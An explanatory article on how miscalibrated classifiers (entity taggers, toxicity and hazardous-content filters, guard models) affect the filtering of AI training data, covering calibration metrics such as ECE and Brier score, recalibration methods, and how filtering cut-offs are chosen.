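# Miscalibrated classifiers in the filtering and tagging of AI training data

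## How classifiers decide what a model is trained on

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from a training corpus, a body of text that often contains hundreds of millions of documents and sometimes billions. Most of this text comes from the web, but developers exclude most of what is on the web. They remove spam, duplicates and text in languages they do not want. Many also remove pornography, abuse or personal data, and a few remove text that could help someone build a weapon. No staff could read so many documents, so developers use classifiers to make these decisions. A classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category or gives a number for how well the text fits the category.

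Three kinds of classifier most directly affect what a model learns about people and about danger. An entity tagger lists the mentions of people, places, organisations or things in a text, each with a type ("person", "place") and sometimes a link to a database entry. A toxicity filter looks for hateful, abusive or sexually explicit text. The simplest kind is a blocklist, which gives a yes or no depending on whether the text contains any listed word. A trained toxicity classifier instead gives a score, usually between 0 and 1. A hazardous-content classifier scores text in the same way for whether it teaches dangerous skills, such as making biological weapons.

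### One page through the pipeline

Suppose a web crawler has saved a local newspaper's article about anthrax in a herd of cattle. The article quotes a farmer who swears, explains how the spores survive in soil, and gives the name and email address of the government vet in charge. The article is ordinary, but nearly every filter could flag something in it.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the few pipelines that outsiders can inspect from end to end, because the Allen Institute for AI published the data and code along with the models. The researchers began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. An extraction program kept the article from each page's HTML code and discarded menus and other clutter. The researchers then filtered the pages with rules that take little compute. A blocklist of web addresses removed spam and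 adult sites, and other rules dropped pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols.

Ettinger and colleagues next identified each document's language with fastText, a very small classifier that looks up a learned list of numbers for each word or word fragment, averages these lists and turns the average into a probability for each language. They kept only English documents. The steps so far cut the pool by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates reduced it to 9.7 billion.

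The anthrax article is in plain English and should pass. Results vary more for other languages. For *FineWeb2*, a corpus covering more than a thousand languages, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) trained small models on text selected at different language-confidence thresholds. The best threshold was 0.8 for Arabic and Russian but around 0.3 for Swahili, where even that removed almost 65% of the pages. The classifier confuses some languages with a close relative, so the same confidence score can mean different things in different languages.

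Quality filtering comes next, and it uses "quality" in a narrow sense. Ettinger and colleagues trained another fastText classifier on two sets of text. The hand-picked set of good text contained chatbot conversations, instructions with answers, and posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The other was a sample of ordinary web pages. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) explains that this kind of classifier outputs the predicted probability that a text belongs to the hand-picked set, so a high score means the text resembles that set. A sober newspaper report on cattle might score low even if it is well written and accurate.

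The score also determines how often a page appears in the training data. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, then repeated the best tiers up to seven times and left out the worst. About 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of the original set, reached the final training mix, though much of the loss came from removing duplicates and foreign-language pages. Developers disagree on how strictly to filter at this step. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text, used a quality classifier only at an extremely low setting, to catch noise. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models, given enough training, are not harmed by nominally poor text and even benefit from it. That result applies to developers who are short of text rather than computing power.

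Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, sort toxicity filters into lists of web addresses, lists of words, and trained classifiers. The word list behind C4, a widely used corpus from 2020, removed any document containing a listed word, so an article could be removed for quoting a farmer who swore once. A trained classifier would score the rest of the text as well. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss multilingual model, describes trained toxicity classifiers for nine languages. The developers removed the 5% of documents in each language with the highest toxicity scores.

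Filters for hazardous knowledge are newer and rarer. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier at Anthropic to find text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a keyword list followed by a classifier for risky biology. An article containing "anthrax" and "spores" is the kind of page such a system has to classify.

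The vet's email address is easy to find because email addresses follow a pattern. The *Apertus* developers used pattern rules to replace email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with a neutral marker. They did not apply these rules to mathematics or code, where the rules too often mistake other text for personal data. Names follow no such pattern, so finding the vet's name takes an entity tagger. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, an audit of filters, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) used the tagger spaCy to pick out personal names, then matched each name to a Wikipedia page and then to an entry in Wikidata, a public database. A vet without an entry would drop out at the matching stage.

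Whether a name should be removed depends on the document. A researcher's name and employer are fine on a conference paper but not on a bank statement. For a separate collection of academic PDFs, Ettinger and colleagues had one language model check the first page for sensitive personal information and a smaller one identify the type of document. Their filtering rules removed 4.9% of the collection.

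Few developers run all of these steps, and the order varies. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline in which fine-tuned language models score every document on several qualities at once, including accuracy, coherence and safety. Commercial developers usually describe their pipelines only in outline. OpenAI's European Union summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content lists quality filtering, deduplication, safety filtering and the reduction of personal information. A reader could not tell from such a list whether the anthrax article was kept.

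### Scores, cut-offs and the two kinds of error

A classifier gives each text a number, called its score. A developer picks a cut-off, which many papers call a threshold, and removes or tags every text that scores above it. How well this works depends partly on the base rate, the share of the corpus that truly belongs to the category being detected.

Take 10,000 invented documents of which 100 are toxic, a base rate of 1%. A toxicity classifier flags 200 of them.

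| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 120 | 9,780 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The 120 harmless documents that the classifier flagged are false positives. The 20 toxic ones that it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged texts that truly belong to the category: 80 out of 200, or 40%. Recall is the share of texts in the category that the classifier flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%. Researchers often fold the two into a single figure, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum:

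F1 = 2 × (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

F1 sits closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a classifier cannot earn a good F1 by flagging everything.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier when the category it looks for is rare. The classifier in the table labels 9,860 documents correctly, or 98.6%, but a program that flagged nothing would label 99% correctly. The classifier wrongly flags only 1.2% of harmless documents, yet most of what it removes is harmless, because harmless documents are so common that these false positives outnumber all the toxic documents. At the same rates, filtering a corpus of 500 million documents would remove 6 million harmless ones and leave 1 million toxic ones.

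Moving the cut-off trades one error for the other. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), Essential AI's report on a large labelled web corpus, gives an example from a simple fastText classifier for mathematics. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier found 74.6% of the pages from a set of trusted mathematics sites while keeping 3.8% of the whole crawl. With a cut-off of 0.1, it found 98.5% of those pages, but using that cut-off would have meant keeping 47.9% of the crawl, nearly all of it not mathematics.

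### Why the classifiers are cheap and their errors expensive

A large modern language model could probably judge the anthrax article well, but using one to judge billions of pages would take too much computing time. Essential AI had a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) label a sample of pages, then trained a model one sixty-fourth the size to imitate the labels. The small model ran 50 times faster and still needed about 90,000 hours of graphics-processor time to label 23.6 billion documents. The large model would have needed around 4.5 million hours.

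Many developers use even smaller classifiers, such as fastText. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Ultra-FineWeb* that a classifier built on a language model needs about 6,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, to classify 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. FastText takes 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 ordinary processors and no graphics chip. Penedo and colleagues likewise rejected transformer-based language identifiers, which use the same design as modern language models, as too slow and expensive for a corpus of this size. But fastText averages word statistics, so it has little means of telling a farmer's oath from an insult, or a news report from a manual.

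Similar classifiers also check the questions and answers that pass through finished chatbots. Errors there tend to be noticed, because a user who is refused an answer to a harmless question can complain, and the developer can adjust the cut-off the same day. Errors in a training filter are harder to notice, because nobody sees the removed pages and the model's output doesn't show what they contained. Outsiders can seldom check either, because most developers now publish neither their filtering scripts nor the results, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 technical reports.

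If someone does notice the miscalibration, the most thorough remedy is to train the model again. For the larger Olmo 3 model, that would mean repeating about 47 days of pretraining (the first and longest stage) and its follow-up stages, on as many as 1,024 H100s. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the whole run at $2.75 million, and Olmo 3 is a modest model by commercial standards. Filtering takes far less computation than training. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their corpus in about a day and a half on 80 H100s, using under 1% of the computation that training took, but they had to train a new model from scratch for each filter they compared. A developer can also add lost text back at a later stage of training, if someone knows what is missing.

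### Miscalibration, and two faults that get mistaken for it

A classifier is calibrated when its scores match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the pages that a toxicity classifier scores at about 0.8 should be toxic. If only 30% are, the classifier is miscalibrated at that score, and anyone who reads 0.8 as "probably toxic" will be wrong about most of those pages. People also use "miscalibrated" loosely for any filter that removes the wrong pages, but this confuses three different faults that need different repairs.

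One way a classifier can fail is by ranking text poorly. If it gives an article about anthrax a higher toxicity score than a racist rant, no cut-off will remove the rant and keep the article, so only a better classifier helps. To compare classifiers on ranking alone, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a study of removing medical text, set each classifier's cut-off so that it flagged exactly 20% of tokens. Because the amount was fixed, any difference between the resulting models had to come from which tokens were flagged.

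A classifier can rank pages perfectly and still be miscalibrated. If every score from a good classifier were halved, the order of the pages would stay the same, but a filter with its cut-off at 0.5 would remove nothing. How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. The *Apertus* developers trained their toxicity classifiers on sets that were half toxic, a far higher share than one would expect on the web, so there is little reason to read the scores as frequencies. The mismatch did no harm because they removed the top 5% in each language, which depends only on order. The drawback is that they remove 5% whether a language's pages are 1% toxic or 10%. Wang and colleagues also used an evenly split set to train for quality, but they kept the default cut-off of 0.5 to avoid tuning it, so the scale of the scores directly determines how much text survives.

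The remaining fault is error concentrated on one kind of text. If 500 of the harmless documents in the table are in a minority dialect, and 90 of the 120 false positives are among them, the filter removes 18% of the harmless dialect text and about 0.3% of other harmless text. Precision, recall and F1 do not change. Even a classifier whose scores match frequencies across the whole corpus can be badly miscalibrated for one group, if opposite errors elsewhere cancel out the difference.

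Arnett and colleagues found this kind of error when they tested an existing toxicity classifier, trained on present-day web text, on a sample of public-domain documents. It tended to give higher toxicity scores to texts with many capital letters, and it seemed oversensitive to words such as "fear" and "army". Their corpus consisted mostly of books and periodicals from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, where these errors would probably matter more than in a modern web corpus.

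## What a confidence score means and why it is often wrong

Calibration, the agreement between scores and observed frequencies, has an exact definition. Let s be the score that a classifier gives a text, and let y be 1 if the text truly belongs to the category and 0 if it does not. The classifier is perfectly calibrated on a corpus if, for every value of s,

P(y = 1 | s) = s

The left-hand side is the share of texts with score s that belong to the category. The definition applies to groups of texts because any single page is either toxic or not. Calibration also depends on the corpus, so a classifier can be calibrated on newspaper comments and badly miscalibrated on novels.

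*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which much later work builds on, uses a slightly different definition. It compares confidence, the probability that a classifier gives to its chosen answer, with how often that answer is right. A toxicity score of 0.1 counts as 0.9 confidence in "harmless".

The difference between calibrated scores and calibrated confidence can matter for a filter. Suppose a classifier gives half its texts a toxicity score of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, but only 80% of the first group and none of the second are toxic. Every score is 0.1 too high. Yet the classifier's confidence in its chosen label is always 0.9, and that label is right 90% of the time, so a test of confidence would find nothing wrong. Papers on moderation classifiers mostly measure calibration by confidence.

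### Measuring the gap

Few texts share exactly the same score, so researchers check calibration over ranges of scores, called bins. They sort texts with known labels into these bins and compare the average score in each bin with the share of its texts that belong to the category. A reliability diagram plots the average score on the horizontal axis and this share on the vertical axis. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the scores are too high.

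Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between score and frequency, weighted by how many texts each bin holds:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share in category − average score|

Here n_b is the number of texts in bin b and N is the total. The table gives a worked example with 1,000 invented texts, of which 102 are toxic.

| Score range | Texts | Average score | Share toxic | Gap | Gap × share of all texts |
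|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 700 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.021 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 120 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.018 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.020 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.018 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.010 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | | 0.087 |

The ECE is 0.087. Scores in the top bin are 25 points too high, but the bin adds only 0.010 to the ECE because it contains so few texts. Weighting bins by size is a weakness when the category is rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 documents, a classifier flagged 200, of which 80 were toxic. If it had scored all 200 at 0.9 and the rest at 0.002, its ECE would look excellent at about 0.01, even though scores for the pages the filter removed would be 50 points too high on average. Guo and colleagues also describe maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, for uses where one bad range could do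 harm. In the table it is 0.30.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between score and truth:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (s − y)²

A toxic text scored 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and a harmless text scored 0.9 adds 0.81. If every text in the table had its bin's average score, the Brier score would be 0.084. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that such scores split into parts, one of which is calibration error. In the example, the squared gaps account for 0.016, and the other 0.068 comes from the classifier's failure to separate toxic texts from harmless ones.

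ECE alone is a poor way to choose a classifier because it doesn't measure how well the classifier separates toxic texts from the rest. A program that scored every text at 0.102, the share of toxic texts in the sample, would have an ECE of zero but be useless as a filter. Its Brier score would be 0.092, worse than that of the flawed classifier in the table.

The reverse also happens. Halving the scores in the earlier example preserved their ranking but ruined their calibration, and stretching scores does the same. The effect of stretching is easier to see with odds, which are the score divided by one minus the score. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9. A neural classifier computes the logarithm of the odds, called the logit, and then converts it to a score between 0 and 1.

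Suppose a perfectly calibrated toxicity classifier gives equal numbers of texts the scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and someone multiplies every logit by three. The scores become 0.001, 0.07, 0.5, 0.93 and 0.999. The texts stay in the same order, so measures of ranking don't change, including AUC, the chance that a random toxic text scores higher than a random harmless one. But the ECE rises from 0 to 0.13. A developer who set the cut-off at 0.9 to remove only texts with at least a 90% chance of being toxic would now remove texts with as little as a 68% chance.

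### Why scores and frequencies part

Texts about weapons or abuse are rare on the web, so developers gather extra ones to train on. O'Brien and colleagues trained their biology filter on 198,184 documents, of which 67,517, or 34%, belonged to the target category. A classifier that learns such a mix well gives scores that match frequencies in the mix, and those scores are too high for a corpus in which the category is rarer. If only the proportions differ, and the texts within each class look the same in both places, one multiplication corrects the scores:

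corrected odds = odds of the score × (odds of the category in the corpus ÷ odds of the category in training)

The category makes up 34% of the classifier's training set, so its odds there are 0.34/0.66, or about 0.515. If it makes up 1% of the corpus, its odds there are 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. Dividing the corpus odds by the training odds gives a correction factor of 0.0196. A score of 0.5 has odds of 1, so multiplying by this factor gives corrected odds of 0.0196, which is a probability of about 2%.

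| Score, with 34% in training | True chance if the category is 1% of the corpus | True chance if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 66% |
| 0.99 | 66% | 96% |

The right-hand column is there because many classifiers run on only part of the corpus. If a keyword list has already picked out the suspicious pages, the category will be more common among them than on the web at large, and the correction must use that higher rate.

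Developers have to estimate the share of pages in the category, and small samples give rough estimates. If people label 1,000 random pages and find 10 in the category, the true share could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.8%. A score of 0.5 would then correspond to a probability between 1% and 3.4%.

The correction keeps texts in the same order, so developers who remove or keep a fixed fraction, as the *Apertus* developers did, can skip it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes another such filter, a fastText classifier trained on balanced classes to tell the best tenth of documents from the rest. Its developers kept the top 10% of tokens by score.

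Even with the right proportions, neural classifiers tend to be overconfident, partly because of how they are trained. Training reduces a penalty, usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer. Raising that probability from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by making its probabilities more extreme, even though new examples are no easier to classify.

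Guo and colleagues found that, late in the training of a 110-layer image classifier, the penalty on unseen images rose while the error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%. The network was becoming more accurate but less calibrated. Deeper and wider networks generally had higher ECE, though they don't claim that size causes the problem.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes an extreme case in a guard model, a classifier that checks users' requests to a chatbot and the chatbot's answers. The guard model wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1, which left almost no room to adjust the cut-off. When the researchers limited false positives to 1% of harmless content, the model's recall fell to about a tenth of its previous level.

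A change of genre can also make the scores unreliable, and the odds correction does not help there because the texts are different. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024). One model, WildGuard, had an ECE of 0.05 on a set of prompts designed to provoke needless refusals and 0.34 on a moderation dataset from OpenAI. Another, Llama-Guard, had an ECE of 0.11 on answers written by Llama 2 and 0.49 on answers written by Solar. Both sets of answers came from the same set of attacks, so changing the model that wrote them was enough to make the scores unreliable.

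Liu and colleagues also gave the guard models an input containing only the word "unsafe". Llama-Guard's probability for "safe" was 18%, down from 76% for a blank input. If a corpus filter is this sensitive to single words, its scores will shift in genres that use those words more often, as safety manuals would with "unsafe".

Document length is a less obvious cause. Classifiers can read only so much text at once, so developers cut long documents into chunks and combine the results. O'Brien and colleagues flagged a document if any of its chunks scored above the cut-off. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks. For a harmless document of n chunks, if errors in different chunks are independent, the chance of a wrong flag is

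1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and a filter removes every document with at least one flagged chunk, the chance of losing a harmless document depends on its length. If errors were independent, that chance would be 1% for one chunk, 18% for 20 chunks and 63% for 100. Real errors are not independent, since a classifier that misclassifies one page of a virology textbook will probably misclassify the next. The true figure for 20 chunks is therefore likely to be between 1% and 18%. Such a filter still removes harmless books and long papers more often than harmless short pages.

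The highest chunk score isn't the probability that the whole document contains hazardous material. If 20 independent chunks each had a calibrated score of 0.05, the chance that at least one was hazardous would be 64%, but the highest score would be 0.05.

*Edu-QuRating* (2026) describes a filter that scored 322 million texts for educational quality in chunks of 512 tokens and averaged the chunk scores for each document. Averaging makes sense for quality, which is spread over a whole text, but it would be risky for hazards, which may appear in only one chunk. If one chunk scored 0.95 and 19 others scored 0.01, the average would be 0.057, and the dangerous passage would stay in the corpus.

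A classifier can be well calibrated on average but miscalibrated for particular groups. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained a small language model on 160,000 online comments and tested it on 20,000 more. Its overall expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.013, but on comments that mentioned an identity group, ECE ranged from 0.039 for women to 0.144 for Jewish people. The classifier was overconfident on these comments. For example, it gave the harmless sentence "His skin is white like the Clintons" a toxicity score of 0.91. The overall ECE was still low because about 91% of the test comments mentioned no identity group, and the classifier was well calibrated on those.

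Some of the 0.144 ECE for the Jewish group is probably noise. The group had only 83 test comments, which Surana spread over 15 bins. With so few comments in a bin, the share of toxic ones will differ from the average score by chance, and every such difference counts toward ECE. The group mentioning women had 566 comments, and its ECE was still about four times the 0.010 that Surana measured on comments with no identity group.

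Surana also tried two training methods meant to treat groups more fairly. The first gave more weight to comments from rare groups. It got better at ranking toxic comments that don't mention an identity above harmless ones that do, but it widened the calibration gaps between groups to as much as 0.23. The second concentrated training on whichever group the model was doing worst on. It removed the gaps, but left the scores poorly calibrated for every group. ECE on comments without identity mentions rose from 0.010 to 0.118.

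### Recalibration and its limits

The usual fixes for miscalibration leave the classifier unchanged and fit a function that corrects its scores. They all require reliably labelled texts that the classifier did not train on. Guo and colleagues assume that these texts come from the same distribution as the texts the classifier will later score. For a corpus filter, that would mean labelling pages from the corpus itself.

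Temperature scaling learns a single number, T, and divides every logit z by it:

new score = σ(z / T), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a logit back into a score

A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. The temperature is the only number to estimate, which makes the method easy to fit, and Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective against ordinary overconfidence. But a score of 0.5 has a logit of zero, and dividing zero by any temperature leaves it unchanged. Temperature scaling therefore cannot make the change from 0.5 to 0.02 that the odds correction requires.

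Platt scaling learns a shift as well as a scale:

new score = σ(a × z + b)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b set to zero. The odds correction is also a special case, with a equal to 1 and b equal to the logarithm of the ratio, about −3.9 in the example with 34% and 1%. Platt scaling can therefore correct overconfidence and a wrong base rate together, as long as the labelled texts contain the category in its true proportion or the developer weights them to match. A random sample of 400 pages would contain only about four from a category with a 1% share, so a developer would do better to label extra high-scoring pages and weight them down afterwards.

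Some distortions cannot be corrected with a scale and a shift. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps to the labelled texts, which can follow any shape as long as a higher old score never gets a lower new one. If the shares of toxic texts in three neighbouring bins of equal size were 15%, 25% and 20%, the method would give the lowest bin a score of 0.15 and merge the other two at 0.225, because the new scores cannot fall as the old ones rise. This flexibility requires more labelled texts, since each step needs enough of its own. Texts on the same step also get the same score, so a developer can no longer place a cut-off between them.

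Because labels from the right source are often missing, Liu and colleagues tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. They fed each guard a blank input, took its answer as a measure of built-in bias, and divided later answers by it. This slightly reduced the average error on users' prompts for five of six guards but raised WildGuard's from 0.14 to 0.24. On chatbot answers, it raised the error of the guard MD-Judge from 0.11 to 0.33. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) took a different approach and found that training guards to score paraphrases consistently also improved their calibration.

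No function of the score alone can fix poor ranking. When Surana applied the comment classifier to a set of social media posts, its AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.564 (random scores would get 0.5). A single function also cannot fix errors that differ between groups. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability for most comments but 60% for comments that mention an identity, any single replacement value will be wrong for at least one group.

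Surana searched for the best temperature and found it was 1, which leaves the scores unchanged. Separate cut-offs for each group did little better, because the classifier gave some harmless comments the same high scores as toxic ones. A separate Platt curve for each group could in principle correct the probabilities, but it would need many more labels and a reliable way to tell which group a text belongs to, and it would not improve the ranking within a group.

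### How far off real classifiers are

Most published measurements come from moderation, where people check comments or chatbot conversations. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven datasets. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that takes a question about a text and gives a probability for each possible answer. The table lists their results alongside those above.

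| Source | What the researchers tested | ECE | ECE with one fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Nine guard models, averages over datasets | 0.11–0.29 | Between 0.03 lower and 0.03 higher |
| Hu | Six general-purpose models | 0.13–0.37 | 2.8 to 6 times lower |
| *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* | A guard that gives only a label | 0.043 | 0.015 |
| Surana | A toxicity classifier for comments | 0.013 | Unchanged |
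| Šuppa and Kopčan | Jev, a general text classifier | 0.206 | 0.048 |

The first two rows probably differ largely because of where the labelled texts came from. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half. Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on one small dataset and applied it to all the others, which is closer to what a developer does when applying an already calibrated classifier to a new corpus. There, the method helped most guards a little on average but made MD-Judge's calibration worse, from 0.114 to 0.145.

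Šuppa and Kopčan's result is encouraging because they needed only 400 items to cut the error by more than three quarters. On a task of sorting pairs of events by time, they also fitted a separate shift for each possible answer. Unlike a temperature, these shifts can change which answer has the highest probability, and the model's score rose from 54.3 to 60.0. But Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and rescaling cannot recover the lost digits. On one set of customer requests, the correct answer had a probability of exactly zero in 1.8% of cases.

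Hu's results also show that a model's overall ECE is a poor guide to the kind of mistakes it makes. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. It flagged almost everything as harmful with high confidence, so it was usually right about harmful items and badly wrong about harmless ones. OLMo 2 7B, the best calibrated of the five models Hu ranked, missed 54% of the harmful items.

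Guards built for moderation were better calibrated on average than general-purpose models, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.13 against about 0.21 on data the guards had not trained on. But accurate classifiers are not always well calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the lowest average ECE among the guards was 0.0875, and two of the most accurate guards, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, had less reliable confidence scores.

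These figures do not carry over directly to a training corpus, because half of Hu's items were harmful. Even a model calibrated on that mix would be far off on a corpus where 1% of pages are harmful. By the odds correction, a page it scored at 0.9 would have about an 8% chance of being harmful.

Papers on training-data filters usually report precision, recall or F1, and none appears to report a calibration error. For instance, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports an F1 of 0.941 for its document classifier on test data. F1 measures a classifier's performance at one cut-off and on one mix of texts, so a developer cannot use it to work out what a score of 0.5 means in the corpus.

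Measuring calibration would not be very expensive. A developer has already scored every page and so knows how many pages fall in each score range. Labelling 200 random pages from each of ten ranges would give the share in each range that actually belong to the predicted class, with a standard error of at most about 3.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to draw the reliability diagram for the actual corpus.

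## How the cut-off is chosen

Developers set cut-offs in four main ways. They remove a fixed share of the corpus, maximise F1 on labelled texts, train models at several cut-offs and compare them, or weigh the harm of losing a good text against the harm of keeping a bad one. Only the last method needs calibrated scores, but calibration also matters for the others when one cut-off is used for several languages, sources or classifiers.

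### Four rules

To remove a fixed share of a corpus, a developer scores a sample, sorts the scores and finds the value that separates, say, the worst 5% from the rest. *Fanar* (2025), a report on an Arabic-centred AI platform, did this with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. It set a separate cut-off for each dataset, removing the 5% of text with the highest perplexity from each.

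This rule uses only the order of the scores. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal quality classifier, trained on equal numbers of hand-picked and ordinary web documents, gives a text the score

s = r / (r + 1)

Here r is the text's probability in the hand-picked set divided by its probability in the web set. A different training mix would change the scores but not their order.

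The share of text removed may depend on how much the developer can spare. For *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus of three trillion tokens, a cut-off of 0.4 for hateful and sexual text removed 5.5–7.3% of the data. The developers chose 0.4 to keep the corpus at its planned size, although a far lower cut-off generally gave better models.

To maximise F1, the developer computes it on a labelled test set at every possible cut-off and keeps the cut-off with the highest score. Which cut-off scores highest depends on the mix of texts in the test set. Suppose a toxicity classifier has two possible cut-offs. The lower one catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, while the higher one catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.2%. On a test set that is half toxic, the lower cut-off has the better F1, at 0.92 against 0.75. On a corpus that is 1% toxic, its F1 is only 0.26, against 0.67 for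 the higher cut-off, and 85% of the texts it removes are harmless.

The best cut-off can also move when developers retrain the classifier. *Perplexed by Quality* (2022) used a language model trained on harmful text, so low perplexity marked a page as harmful. The cut-off with the highest F1 was 2,906. For a new model trained on more data and tested on a new validation set, the best cut-off was 13.51.

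Some developers aim for a particular precision or recall instead. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing one subject, medicine, during pretraining, used a document classifier that reached an F1 of 0.78 at its best cut-off. The training method pushed the model away from every selected document, so selecting a non-medical document would damage the model's other skills. The researchers therefore took only the highest-scoring documents, up to 5% of the corpus's tokens. The resulting cut-off of 0.75 had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.51, which works out to an F1 of 0.66.

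Recall has the advantage of not depending on the base rate, because it is calculated only from texts in the category. *CRC-Screen* (2026), a study on screening synthetic DNA orders, set its cut-off on a sample with one hazardous sequence for every two harmless ones, though hazards make up well under 1% of real orders. A sample of the same size with realistic proportions would have contained too few hazards to put a useful limit on the share missed. However, false alarms would make up a much larger share of flagged orders in real use than in the sample.

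Training models at several cut-offs comes closest to measuring what the developer wants, but each cut-off needs its own model. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compared four quality cut-offs between 0.7 and 0.975, as well as a reversed filter that removed the best documents. The best cut-off depends on the test. When Nait Saada and colleagues kept smaller and smaller shares of a web corpus, their models generally got better at school science questions. But with most of the hand-picked sets they tried, the models eventually got worse at predicting the hand-picked text.

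Under all three rules, calibration makes no difference for a single classifier on a single corpus, because only the order of the scores matters.

The cost rule is different. Let C_FP be the cost of removing a harmless text, C_FN the cost of leaving an unwanted one in, and p the probability that a given text is unwanted. Removing the text costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and keeping it costs p × C_FN. Removal is the cheaper choice when

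(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Solving for p gives the cut-off:

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If leaving in a hazardous page is as bad as losing a harmless one, the cut-off t is 0.5. If it is 19 times as bad, t is 1/20, or 0.05.

The formula gives a probability, so it works only if the scores are probabilities too. Correcting the odds for a 1% base rate turns a score of 0.05 from O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter into a true chance of about 0.1%. Removing everything above 0.05 would then make sense only if keeping a page that should be removed were almost 1,000 times as bad as removing one that should be kept. To remove pages with at least a 5% true chance, the developer would need a cut-off of 0.73.

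A developer with enough labelled pages from the corpus can avoid the problem by counting errors at each cut-off. In a set of 10,000 documents, 100 of them toxic, the lower cut-off in the F1 example catches 30 more toxic documents than the higher one but also removes 475 more harmless ones. The lower cut-off is the better choice if missing a toxic document does more than about 16 times as much harm as removing a harmless one.

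Maximising F1 also implicitly weights missed texts against wrongly flagged ones, but the weighting depends on how good the classifier is, not on how much harm each error does. F1 equals twice the number of correctly flagged texts divided by the sum of all flagged texts and all texts in the category. Flagging one more text with probability p of being in the category adds 2p on average to the top of that fraction and 1 to the bottom, which raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. A classifier whose best F1 is 0.78 therefore has its best cut-off at a true probability of 0.39, the same cut-off as if a missed text were treated as about 1.6 times as bad as a wrongly flagged one.

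### Where calibration matters again

Combining classifiers can turn a calibration error into a ranking error. Suppose a developer averages toxicity scores from two classifiers, A and B, for each page. B is calibrated, but A was trained on a mix with 34% toxic text, while only 1% of the corpus is toxic. A score of 0.9 from A therefore corresponds to a 15% chance that a page is toxic, and a score of 0.1 to a 0.2% chance. One page scores 0.9 from A and 0.3 from B, and another scores 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. The first page ranks as more toxic, with an average of 0.60 against 0.45. With A's scores corrected, the averages are 0.22 and 0.40, so the second page ranks as more toxic.

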